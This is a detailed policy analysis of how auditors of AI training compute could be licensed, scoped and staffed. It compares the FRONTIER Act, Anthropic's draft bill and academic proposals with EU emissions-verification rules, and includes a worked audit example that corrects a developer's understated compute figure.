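The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main AI safety bill before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

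The bill applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It creates two kinds of audit for the larger developers, and the largest need both.

| | Annual compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |
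| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who approves the auditor | The developer | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Required competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety | Technical qualifications that the official reviews as part of a plan |
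| Who signs | The lead auditor | The lead assessment partner or an equivalent official |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

"Demonstrated competence" sounds like the AVR, but the bill doesn't say to whom a compliance auditor must demonstrate it. The developer hires the auditor, so in practice the developer would probably judge the auditor's competence itself.

The licence for verification organisations is a more serious test. An applicant must submit a plan setting out its methods, its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and panels of experts on specific risks can advise on the decision. This review resembles the first stage of accreditation for emissions verifiers. The bill doesn't require anyone to watch the staff at work, although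 the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings.

A verifier can lose its licence if new technology has made its methods obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards. The second ground doesn't apply if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out. This ground ties the licence to the verifier's results more directly than any of the emissions rules do. It could also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by recommending fixes for everything.

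The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. People could sue only over death or serious injury that a verifier caused through wilful misconduct. A licensed AI verifier would therefore have much less to insure than an emissions verifier, which has to consider insurance for its mistakes.

The bill does less to separate roles. A verifier may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists if it remains fully responsible. A named person must certify the report, but nobody outside the team has to review the file first. The licence also has no scopes, so a verifier that understands biological weapons but not cybersecurity would need to hire help, and the Under Secretary would judge from the plan whether that help was good enough. The Under Secretary could probably require an outside review or create narrower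 licences through regulations, since the bill allows any further rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system.

Some states are also moving toward requiring independent audits. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which differs from similar laws in California and New York mainly in its independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new auditing duties of this kind, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

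### Should AI evaluators need a licence?

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

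Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. An evaluator therefore wouldn't have to prove its competence to anyone, and it could assess risks it doesn't understand.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The factory audits give this some support, because auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid them. A licence wouldn't remove the pressure, since developers would still choose their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, but verifiers who gave in would risk losing their licence.

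Two other objections concern what would happen if the evaluators did poor work. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits, says a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least create rules that can change over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that the evaluator a developer picks may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

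Mowshowitz also quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who says the draft put the company's existing policy ideas into legislative language and didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law. Anthropic plans to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators. State standards could fill the gap, but evaluators might then face different requirements in different states.

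Cimino's reply covers overriding state law, blocking dangerous models, risk thresholds and updates, but doesn't treat licensing as a separate issue. Anthropic doesn't seem to oppose licensing in principle. Its June framework includes "evaluator licensing" among the functions that Congress might take over from the states (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the same framework would require developers above certain compute and financial thresholds to hire at least one independent evaluator.

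Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see licensing as a way to keep the rules flexible. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent AI verification, says competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government revokes the licences of those whose work fails. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King similarly argues for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. OpenAI also supports the bill's independent audits, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

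Industry is not united, however. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier version of the bill.

One practical reason to prefer registration is that it would be quicker than licensing. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Licensing would also let officials decide who may inspect a developer, and they could misuse that power to favour friendly verifiers or exclude critics. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the company's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch".

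These drawbacks are real, but they are better arguments for temporary licences and a licensing body independent of politicians than for self-certification. Competition alone can't be relied on to raise standards. Customers in most markets eventually leave a supplier that does poor work, but a developer with something to hide might prefer such an evaluator.

### Building an auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, including their security, governance and internal use of AI. It sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor relies on what the company says.

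| Level | Who audits | What the audit could establish about hidden training runs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Nothing; the auditor largely trusts the company | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Accredited organisations, with a lead auditor and possibly specialist subcontractors | Still unable to detect them | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several accredited auditors over several years | No undisclosed runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
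| 4: very high | Accredited lead auditors, many subcontractors and probably a government | Even relatively small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet technically feasible, but thought heavy investment might make them feasible in 2027.

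To qualify auditors, they propose an accreditation programme with "tiered certifications and specialty endorsements". The endorsements could work like activity scopes, covering areas such as security and biosafety separately. They also want a supervisory body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

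Under the proposal, a lead auditor coordinates the work and takes responsibility for it. At level 3, an oversight body would receive the full reports and could inspect the audit itself. This is closer to an accreditation body's file review than to a check by an independent reviewer who can stop a bad report before the firm issues it. Some of the paper's nearly 50 contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the work well but may also benefit if audits become compulsory.

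In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked what a profession would need. They interviewed 15 people who knew about AI audits, model evaluation, technical standards or professional training. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how to apply these requirements and how much of each a practitioner should have.

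They also supported accreditation and certification but disagreed about who should provide them, and some doubted that certificates would make audits more consistent. Some felt that technical standards gave auditors useful clarity, while others felt that standards could restrict what auditors examined. A checklist could restrict a compute auditor in this way if it covered the main training run but not the generation of synthetic data.

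Groves and colleagues recommend separating the skills every practitioner needs from those needed in particular contexts, and certifying people through modular "tracks". Someone could qualify in general auditing first and add a specialism later. Emissions rules make a similar distinction, but they also prevent a firm from signing reports outside its scope. Completing a track would only show what a person knows, unless a law or client required that track for particular work.

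The study's fifteen interviews can show what practitioners disagree about, but not how common each view is or whether certification improves audits. The study also covers AI assurance in general, including tools used in finance and social media, so the technical knowledge it discusses may not include knowledge of large training runs.

Its glossary gives a reason to be careful with the word "independent". Groves and colleagues call an auditor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company under review, and "third-party" only if it doesn't. By that definition, emissions verifiers, the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and the evaluators in Anthropic's draft are all second parties. They may still be impartial, but the contract is one reason their qualifications shouldn't depend on the client's opinion.

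### Who would check the compute figure?

The emissions model combines separate roles, demonstrated competence and limited scope. The table compares the AI rules and proposals on each.

| Rule or proposal | Separate roles | Demonstrated competence | Limited scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Yes | Yes, including observation at work | By technical area |
| AI Act notified bodies | Not specified | The authority assesses the body | By type of AI system |
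| EU code of practice | No | The developer judges | By risk, but the developer decides |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audits | Lead auditor only | Required, but no outside test | No |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Lead partner and specialist subcontractors | The official reviews a plan | No, unless regulations add it |
| Anthropic's draft | No standards | Self-certified | No |
| Brundage and colleagues | Lead auditor and specialist subcontractors | Accreditation | Specialty endorsements |
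| Groves and colleagues | Not specified | Certification | Modular tracks |

Brundage and colleagues come closest to asking for skill in measuring compute. They describe "compute accounting", or tracking a company's computing power to confirm that it was used as described and to look for undisclosed runs. But they present this as a method, not as a skill auditors must have, and the expertise they ask for is in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. An auditor could have expertise in all four areas and still confuse a model's total parameters with its active ones.

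They also expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust, because compute accounting is technically difficult. That seems too pessimistic for a compute auditor's narrower job of recalculating the figure for one declared model. Unlike proving that a company has no hidden training runs, which requires evidence about all its chips, this mainly requires the architecture file, step logs and job records, which a level 2 auditor could reasonably ask to see.

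This calculation can decide whether the FRONTIER Act's rules apply to a particular model. The bill's threshold is 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the bill's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, which the EU's guidelines often count. Even so, neither kind of auditor has to recalculate the total.

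A licensed verifier could ask for the records, because the bill gives it access to any information reasonably necessary for its assessment. But a developer that reports 9 × 10^25 operations for its largest model would fall outside the bill, whatever its revenue, and wouldn't have to hire a verifier. If its true total were 1.1 × 10^26, the audit that might have uncovered the error wouldn't happen.

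## How could roles and scopes for compute audits be drawn?

Compute audits could keep the four roles used in emissions verification, have the reviewer also recalculate the total, and use two scopes that separate routine training runs from difficult ones. No published proposal appears to set out roles or scopes for this work, so the design below is the author's own, based on the emissions rules, except where a source is credited.

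### The nearest published proposals

The closest official text concerns advisers rather than auditors. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (June 2025) invited experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. One of the eight areas of expertise it lists is measuring compute, including "verification protocols for compute claims". Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of influential research and independence from AI developers. They had to show expertise in only one area, so a panel member who qualified through knowledge of biological weapons may know nothing about measuring compute.

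The Commission has since filled all 60 seats. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists technical auditing among the members' backgrounds, and its *AI Scientific Panel* lists compute measurement among their fields. The panel's secretariat can appoint a rapporteur and several contributors for a particular opinion, which loosely resembles a lead auditor with experts. But the panel has no equivalent of the independent reviewer, and it doesn't sign off developers' figures. Its members also can't have contracts with developers, so a compute auditor paid by developers couldn't join. The panel would be better placed to help write competence criteria for auditors than to carry out audits itself.

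In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want developers to give auditors an itemised report that shows the calculation for each activity, such as pre-training or fine-tuning, and justifies every estimate and exclusion. A lead auditor could assign the items to different people, though the paper doesn't discuss who those people should be.

The best precedent in computing for personal qualifications is TPC, an industry body that publishes performance tests for database systems. Under revision 6.4 of its policies, candidates applied to audit specific tests and could be required to score at least 85% on a written exam for each one. They then worked as apprentices to a certified auditor and had a technical interview. People with earlier TPC auditing experience could skip the exam and the apprenticeship.

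A compute scheme could copy this sequence and base the exam on altered cluster logs. TPC also lets member companies challenge a published result, but a compute scheme couldn't copy that safeguard because AI developers won't show their training logs to competitors. It would therefore have to rely more on the reviewer inside the audit firm.

### Which skills belong to which role?

| Role | Must be able to do | Can leave to someone else |
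|---|---|---|
| Every auditor | Use both compute formulas, apply the legal counting rules, tell active from total parameters, choose the right peak rate, and trace step logs and job records to the total | Explaining an unfamiliar chip or training pipeline |
| Lead auditor | All of the above, plus judge where the total is most likely to be wrong, trace the released model's checkpoints to find missing stages, settle unclear counting questions and lead a team | Detailed tests of one chip, pipeline or meter |
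| Technical expert | Explain and test one subject, such as custom chips, reinforcement learning pipelines or power metering, and recognise when a finding affects the total | Everything outside that subject |
| Independent reviewer | Everything a lead auditor can do, plus recompute the total from the file without help | Running profilers and reading meters |

Auditors can leave a subject to an expert if they can test the expert's answer against other records. For example, if a specialist in a custom chip reports that it ran at 15% of its peak, the auditors can multiply that by the hours on the cloud provider's invoice and see whether the result fits the reported total. They can likewise check the accelerator-hours against a metering specialist's reading in kilowatt-hours.

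Reinforcement learning is harder to delegate. An expert can explain where the pipeline generates answers, scores them and throws some away, but the auditors must still decide which answers count toward the legal total, and they need to understand the logs to do so. Erben and colleagues say they have limited insight into how reinforcement learning for reasoning works, because few developers publish details. Auditors will probably need experts for this work for longer than for pre-training.

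The counting rules should never be left to an expert, because they differ between laws and change over time. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines supported counting the teacher models used for distillation, but the final guidelines leave out the teacher's training. An engineer who learned the draft rule could calculate carefully and still wrongly include that training.

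The reviewer's duty to recompute goes further than the emissions rules do. With the inputs in the file, recalculating training compute takes a few multiplications. Many of the worst errors come from combining two figures that are each correct, such as multiplying a chip's 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against its 16-bit peak. A reviewer who only checks each figure against its source document could miss such an error.

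The reviewer should be able to reproduce:

- the parameter estimate, from the architecture file and the number of tokens
- the hardware estimate, from accelerator-hours, peak rates and utilisation
- the compute for generating answers in reinforcement learning
- the effect of each exclusion on the total.

Ideally, the reviewer would do this before reading the team's calculation, because a number is easy to accept once someone else has justified it. The reviewer also needs to meet the AVR's standard for reviewers rather than CBAM's lower one, because they have to notice records that the lead auditor never requested.

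### Four ways to divide the work

A useful scope should separate skills that really differ, survive changes in technology and give firms enough work to stay in practice.

A scheme could divide scopes by training method, with separate scopes for pre-training, mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and distillation. This is the closest match to the emissions groups, most of which follow an industrial process. It also separates skills well, since an auditor who can add up tokens in a pre-training log may not know that a reinforcement learning log omits discarded answers.

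But one AI model can use all four methods, whereas most nitric acid plants don't also refine oil. A firm would then need every scope for almost every job, so the scopes wouldn't distinguish between firms. They would also go out of date quickly, as the growth of reinforcement learning between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 shows.

Scopes could be drawn by hardware family, with separate ones for Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These would distinguish auditors by their knowledge of each family's datasheets, counters and sensors, but not by their knowledge of the parameter formula, which is the same on every chip. Chip families last longer than training methods, although each new generation brings new number formats and peak rates. The main drawback is that few developers train on some of these chips, so a firm with a scope for only one company's chip might depend on one or two clients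 and be reluctant to upset them.

Data center ownership is a poor basis for dividing auditor certificates into scopes. Records from a rented site can come from an independent provider, while those from a developer's own site mostly come from the developer. These risks differ, but auditors don't need very different knowledge to handle them. Ownership can also change during a run if a developer rents extra capacity. The lead auditor should consider ownership when planning the audit.

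A compute scheme could divide its scopes by difficulty, following emissions groups 1a and 1b, with a standard scope for runs that are easy to count and an unrestricted scope for everything else. This would separate skills less precisely, since the unrestricted scope would cover both custom chips and reinforcement learning. But the regulator could move a technique into the standard scope once auditors had an established way to count it, without redrawing the whole system.

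| Basis for scopes | Separates different skills? | Stable as methods change? | Enough work in each scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes | No | Yes, but most jobs need several scopes |
| Hardware family | Partly | Fairly | Not for custom chips |
| Data-center ownership | Barely | No, it can change during a run | Yes |
| Difficulty | Partly | Yes, if the regulator updates the boundary | Probably, with only two scopes |

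Narrow scopes are especially risky in a field with few clients. Suppose 20 models a year need an audit and five firms share the work equally, so each firm does four. If the scheme combined four training methods with four chip families, it would have 16 scopes. A firm that needed only one scope per audit would then use each about once every four years.

TPC certifies auditors separately for each test, but this hasn't produced a set of specialists, which is a warning for compute audits. TPC's *Who We Are* page lists only one auditor, who holds certifications for nine tests. The page doesn't explain why there is only one, though falling demand for audits could be the reason.

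### A standard scope and an unrestricted scope

Difficulty is the best of the four. The standard scope could cover a model, including a mixture-of-experts model, if its training meets three conditions:

1. The stages after pre-training used less than 20% of the accelerator-hours.
2. All the accelerators are types that the manufacturer sells openly, with published peak rates.
3. The developer knows the size of every model that generated data or acted as a teacher.

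The unrestricted scope would cover everything, including these simpler runs.

The 20% limit comes from Erben and colleagues' cut-off for skipping detailed tracking of minor techniques. It also fits within the Commission's 30% margin of error, because if an auditor completely missed stages that made up 20% of the operations, the true total would be 25% above the reported one.

The limit uses hours because the scheduler records the time even if a developer forgets to count some generated answers and so understates the operations in reinforcement learning. Generation also tends to run at low utilisation, so it usually accounts for a larger share of the hours than of the operations. A limit based on hours therefore moves a run into the unrestricted scope earlier than one based on operations would.

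The weakness of this design is that the unrestricted scope is so broad. A firm could earn it by auditing a reinforcement learning run on Nvidia chips, then accept a client that trains on TPUs. The firm's certificate would cover the job even if none of its staff had ever used a TPU profiler. That leaves the firm to judge its own competence, as group 6 does when a glass specialist takes on a cement works.

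Two practices from emissions verification would reduce the risk. Audit firms could record restrictions for each auditor, such as "custom chips only with an expert", as European co-operation for Accreditation recommends for emissions staff. The accreditation body could also choose which files it reviews so that, over five years, they include a custom chip, a rented site and a large reinforcement learning stage.

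A reinforcement learning add-on, modelled on emissions group 98 and held alongside a basic scope, would be more precise. But if nearly every large model needed the add-on, it would in effect be a second basic scope and would add paperwork. It may be worth adding later if accreditation bodies find that firms with the unrestricted scope often make mistakes when auditing reinforcement learning.

### A two-site engagement

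Suppose a developer reports 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model with 60 billion active parameters. It did the pre-training at its own data center on ordinary GPUs. For reinforcement learning, it generated answers on a cloud provider's custom chips and updated the model at its own site. Its report has three items:

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion tokens | 1.44 × 10^25 |
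| Generating answers | 2 × 60 billion × 50 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Updating the model on selected answers | 6 × 60 billion × 10 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 2.4 × 10^25 |

Pre-training alone exceeds the EU threshold, so a mistake in the other two items can't change the model's legal status. The audit would check whether the figure in the developer's technical documentation is accurate.

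#### Before the contract

The firm first asks for the records that Erben and colleagues think developers should keep: the cluster used in each phase, measured utilisation, the estimation method, training duration and model architecture. The records show 12.5 million GPU-hours at the developer's own site, including 2.5 million for updates during reinforcement learning, and 20 million chip-hours at the rented site.

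Reinforcement learning therefore used 22.5 million of the 32.5 million hours, or 69%, although it accounts for only 40% of the reported operations. The custom chips also fail the second condition for the standard scope, so the firm needs the unrestricted scope on both grounds.

Next, the firm checks whether it can staff the job. The emissions guidance EA-6/03 requires this check to include the reviewer as well as the team. The same rule makes sense for compute audits because a firm with only one person who understands reinforcement learning logs can't use that person as both auditor and reviewer.

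Finding impartial experts may take longer. Many people who know the custom chip will work for the cloud provider, and the best reinforcement learning engineers may have worked for the developer. Under EA-6/03, a firm that uses staff who have given the client technical help faces a high threat to its impartiality. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work. The firm might have to look for experts in universities or supercomputing centers.

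The firm then estimates the time it needs. The AVR, as consolidated by the European Union (2025), requires an emissions verifier to base this estimate on factors including the complexity of the site, the client's data systems and the location of the data. The contract must also let the verifier charge for extra time if it finds errors or unexpectedly complex data. A compute audit needs the same clause, because otherwise the firm loses money when its reviewer asks a question that takes extra time to answer.

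#### The team's work

| Person | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Plans the audit and traces the released model's checkpoints back to the start | Finds no missing training stage, but marks answer generation as the highest risk |
| First auditor, a former emissions verifier | Checks the architecture, pre-training log, job records and electricity meters at the developer's site | Confirms 60 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens and 12.5 million GPU-hours |
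| Second auditor | Checks the reinforcement learning logs and gets the invoice directly from the cloud provider | Confirms the reported token counts and 20 million chip-hours |
| Custom chip expert | Times known calculations and profiles samples of answer generation | Finds a peak of about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 15% utilisation |
| Reinforcement learning expert | Explains how the pipeline generates, scores and selects answers | Describes the scoring and selection steps |

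The first auditor can check the developer's own site without a metering expert. At 1.4 kW per GPU, including its share of the server, 12.5 million GPU-hours should use about 17.5 GWh. The server meters and the electricity supplier's bills are consistent with that figure, after allowing for cooling and other uses.

The second auditor multiplies the logged tokens by two operations per active parameter and gets 6.0 × 10^24 operations, exactly the total the developer reported. The draft accepts that total.

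#### The reviewer's challenge

The reviewer takes the invoice and the chip expert's measurements and calculates:

20 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 8 × 10^14 × 15% = 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 44% more than the draft's figure for generating answers. Each figure in the file matches its source, but nobody on the team had multiplied the invoice hours by the measured rate.

The lead auditor asks the developer, which suggests that the chips were recomputing activations. Recomputation can explain why chips perform more operations than declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that actually takes 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. But developers recompute activations only for the backward pass, and generating answers doesn't involve one, so the reviewer rejects the explanation.

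The reinforcement learning expert then examines the code again and finds that the log starts at the scoring step, so it omits answers that the pipeline had already dropped for reaching the length limit. The developer's storage records show that these answers contained 18 trillion tokens, which adds 2.16 × 10^24 FLOP. The remaining gap is about 1.1 million chip-hours, or 6% of the rented time, and came from restarts and idle chips, according to the provider's job records.

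The lead auditor has to decide whether the dropped answers count, because that is a legal question. Erben and colleagues would allow developers to exclude operations whose outputs are never used to update the model, which could cover these answers. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system. The Commission's guidelines count discarded synthetic data but don't specifically mention unscored answers in reinforcement learning.

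TPC tells its auditors to choose the conservative interpretation when a standard is ambiguous and the evidence doesn't settle the question. The lead auditor therefore includes the answers, since leaving them out would lower the total, and records the reason. The corrected total is 2.62 × 10^25, 9% above the original figure.

That is well within the Commission's 30% margin, so the original report didn't necessarily breach the guidelines. The correction is still worth making, because if the developer used the same log for a model it reported at 9.5 × 10^24, a 9% error would hide that the model had crossed the threshold. The reviewer checks the new calculation, and the firm issues its report.

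#### When should the firm decline?

The firm should decline the contract if it lacks the unrestricted scope, or if it can't name both an auditor who can trace reinforcement learning logs and a reviewer who can recompute them. Hiring an expert wouldn't be enough, because the expert only advises and nobody at the firm could test the advice. The lack of a chip specialist is easier to fix, as long as the firm finds one before it commits to the work.

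Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations without enough expertise could use subcontractors or form consortia. A firm could find an extra auditor this way, but a firm with only the standard scope still shouldn't sign the report. In the emissions system, the accredited firm that holds the contract must issue the report. A compute scheme should keep that rule so that one qualified firm is clearly responsible.

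The firm should also decline if the developer refuses in advance to let the cloud provider share its records. The rented site accounts for 62% of the accelerator-hours, and without those records the firm would have only the developer's own figures for that site.

If the developer refuses access to records after signing, the firm should finish what it can and report the problem. The AVR lets emissions verifiers issue an opinion that the scope of the verification was too limited to reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance. Compute auditors should have the same option. If the firm withdrew instead, the developer could hire another auditor, and the regulator might never learn that the first one hadn't been allowed to see the records.

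## What would make these rules hard to carry over to compute audits?

Compute audits differ from emissions verification in five ways that would strain the rules. No firm has a track record, there are few possible clients, training methods change quickly, developers guard the records an assessor would need, and a skilled auditor can still miss a deliberate lie. The emissions system can handle the first problem and partly address the next three. Detecting fraud requires other evidence. The remedies below are the author's own unless credited to a source.

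### Accrediting a firm that has never done the job

Accreditation bodies normally want to see a firm's work before they approve the firm. Under EA-6/03, a common document from European co-operation for Accreditation, assessors should first watch at least one verification in each cluster of activity groups and read at least one file from each group. No compute auditor could provide that evidence today, because there is no recognised scheme for compute audits.

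The exception for firms without clients would help here, since it allows a firm to be accredited after an office assessment and witnessed later, on its first real jobs. This order suits compute audits, but it depends on having experienced people to evaluate the firm's auditors. A new emissions verifier can hire an evaluator from an established one, but the first compute audit firm would have no established firm to hire from.

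A compute scheme could choose its first evaluators by exam instead. Researchers who measure compute could plant errors in cluster logs, and the candidates who find most of them could then evaluate others. In the first year, the scheme could also have two firms audit the same model separately. If one reports 2.4 × 10^25 operations and the other 3.1 × 10^25, assessors would learn more from tracing the difference than from watching either firm alone. Both figures are far above the EU threshold, so a beginner's mistake on such a model wouldn't change the developer's obligations.

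### How CBAM started in 2026

The EU has just tried to set up a new verification market quickly. The European Commission's rules for CBAM verifiers applied from 1 January 2026, but the accreditation bodies were still preparing. European co-operation for Accreditation set up a task force to agree on common practice, which started work in March. The European Commission (2026) published guidance for verifiers and accreditation bodies on 24 August.

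*Which National Accreditation Bodies accept CBAM applications?*, a summary of the Commission's tables by the consultancy GreenSutra, counts 11 national bodies accepting applications on 10 July and 18 on 7 October. Another six had agreed to offer CBAM accreditation but weren't ready. GMK Center, which follows the steel industry, expected the first verifiers to be accredited around September.

At least two firms had CBAM accreditation by late November. The German accreditation body accredited TÜV SÜD, a large testing company, on 18 November (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026). A week later, CARES, a British certifier of reinforcing steel, announced that the Dutch body had accredited it (Haas, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*, 2026). The Commission plans to list accredited verifiers on its website, but there doesn't appear to be a published total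 yet.

Both firms qualified before the first reporting year had ended, so assessors can't have watched them verify a full year of CBAM data. They may have watched part of a verification or relied on similar work under the EU ETS. Some checks come after a firm qualifies. CARES notes that a verifier must visit the site in person for every first verification in 2026. CARES's own accreditation runs only until December 2027, so the Dutch body will have to reassess it soon after the first round of reports.

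Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* described a "verification bottleneck" in July. The Luxembourg government's environment site, environnement.public.lu, warns of a temporary shortage of verifiers and recommends planning 2026 costs on default values, standard emissions figures that importers may use instead of a plant's own data. Default values can cost an importer much more, but the EU reduced the mark-up on them for 2026 and 2027 because of the possible shortage. Trade can therefore continue while verifiers get ready to check the 2026 data, which they have until September 2027 to do.

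CBAM took more than ten months to reach this point, even though 94 firms were already verifying installations under similar rules. A compute scheme would probably take longer because it would start with no such firms.

A compute audit scheme would also need a fallback for unaudited figures, because the AI Act has no default figure for training compute. A regulator could raise every unaudited figure by 30%, the Commission's margin of error. A reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 1.04 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, until an auditor confirmed the lower number. This would give developers near the threshold a good reason to find an auditor, but raising the figures would probably require a change in the law.

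### Too few clients to stay in practice

Emissions verifiers get plenty of practice. In 2024, the EU ETS had about 8,500 installations, or roughly 90 for each verifier.

No official count exists of the models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or of their developers. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would come close, but it doesn't appear to have published one yet. Outsiders' counts depend on estimates of training compute, and judging by Anthropic's figures, those estimates can be too high.

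Only rough guides exist so far. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) assumed six AI companies when they estimated market concentration in *Public vs Private Bodies*.

Suppose three firms audit 15 models a year for six developers. Each firm would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by upsetting one of them. An emissions verifier that loses one of its 90 installations would lose very little of its income.

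Narrow scopes would also go unused at some firms. Suppose the scheme has a separate scope for custom chips, and two of the six developers train on them. If each developer stays with its auditor, at least one of the three audit firms will get no custom-chip work, however many models the two developers train. Under EA-6/03's rule on unused groups, that firm would normally lose the scope within five years. The two broad scopes proposed earlier largely avoid this, because auditing almost any large model would use the unrestricted scope.

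A firm could keep an unused scope by doing a yearly audit of an old training run with planted errors, as an equivalent way to show its competence. It could also look for clients below the threshold, since developers of smaller general-purpose models have to document their compute too. But few of them would pay for an audit that the law doesn't require, so the regulator might have to fund some practice audits.

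### Criteria that go out of date

The Commission amended the AVR in 2024 and again in June 2025, which is fairly quick for EU law, but putting an amendment into practice takes longer. The Czech accreditation body did not start taking applications for the 2024 fuel supplier group until September 2025.

AI developers changed their methods faster than that. Post-training took about 0.2% of the GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, but the later stages made up an estimated 20% of training compute for R1, which followed within weeks. An exam based on V3's training would have included almost nothing about reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues say of their own study that if they had written it a year earlier, "our recommendations would likely have been different".

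They also think developers may move to continuous training, where a company keeps updating one model instead of completing separate runs. This would disrupt both the timing and the content of audits. An emissions report starts from zero every January, whereas a model's training compute accumulates. Suppose a model has used 8 × 10^24 operations by its annual audit and the developer adds 5 × 10^23 a week. The model would reach the EU threshold four weeks later, 11 months before the next audit.

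Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer notify the Commission when it commits to training that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. An auditor could check that forecast and return when the total gets close to the threshold.

Some of an auditor's knowledge stays current for longer than this. Auditors had to trace job records to a total and tell a chip's peak rate from its actual rate before reasoning models existed, and they still do. The regulation could list these skills and leave particular techniques to guidance, roughly as the AVR already does. EA-6/03 also requires firms to review their competence process at regular intervals.

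The risk is that nobody updates the guidance. The obsolete aviation advice in the Commission's 2012 note does little harm, but a list of techniques for compute audits of the same age would omit whole stages of AI training. The list should therefore expire after a year unless the regulator renews it. Auditors could qualify for each new technique through a short assessment, like the 12 hours that the Czech accreditation body needs to add fuel suppliers to an existing accreditation.

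### Who may watch a secret audit?

An assessor witnessing a compute audit would have to see what the auditor sees, including the architecture file, the training logs and perhaps the code that generates and scores answers. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets. EA-6/03 also requires verifiers to keep their records for at least ten years. This is sensible for gas bills, but an audit firm that stored training methods for that long would be a target for thieves.

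Developers might offer assessors edited records, but an assessor could use these only to judge whether the auditor is methodical, not to notice that a reinforcement learning stage is missing. It would be better to let one vetted assessor see everything at the developer's site, without taking copies. Stein and colleagues similarly recommend security clearances for people who examine the inner workings of highly capable models.

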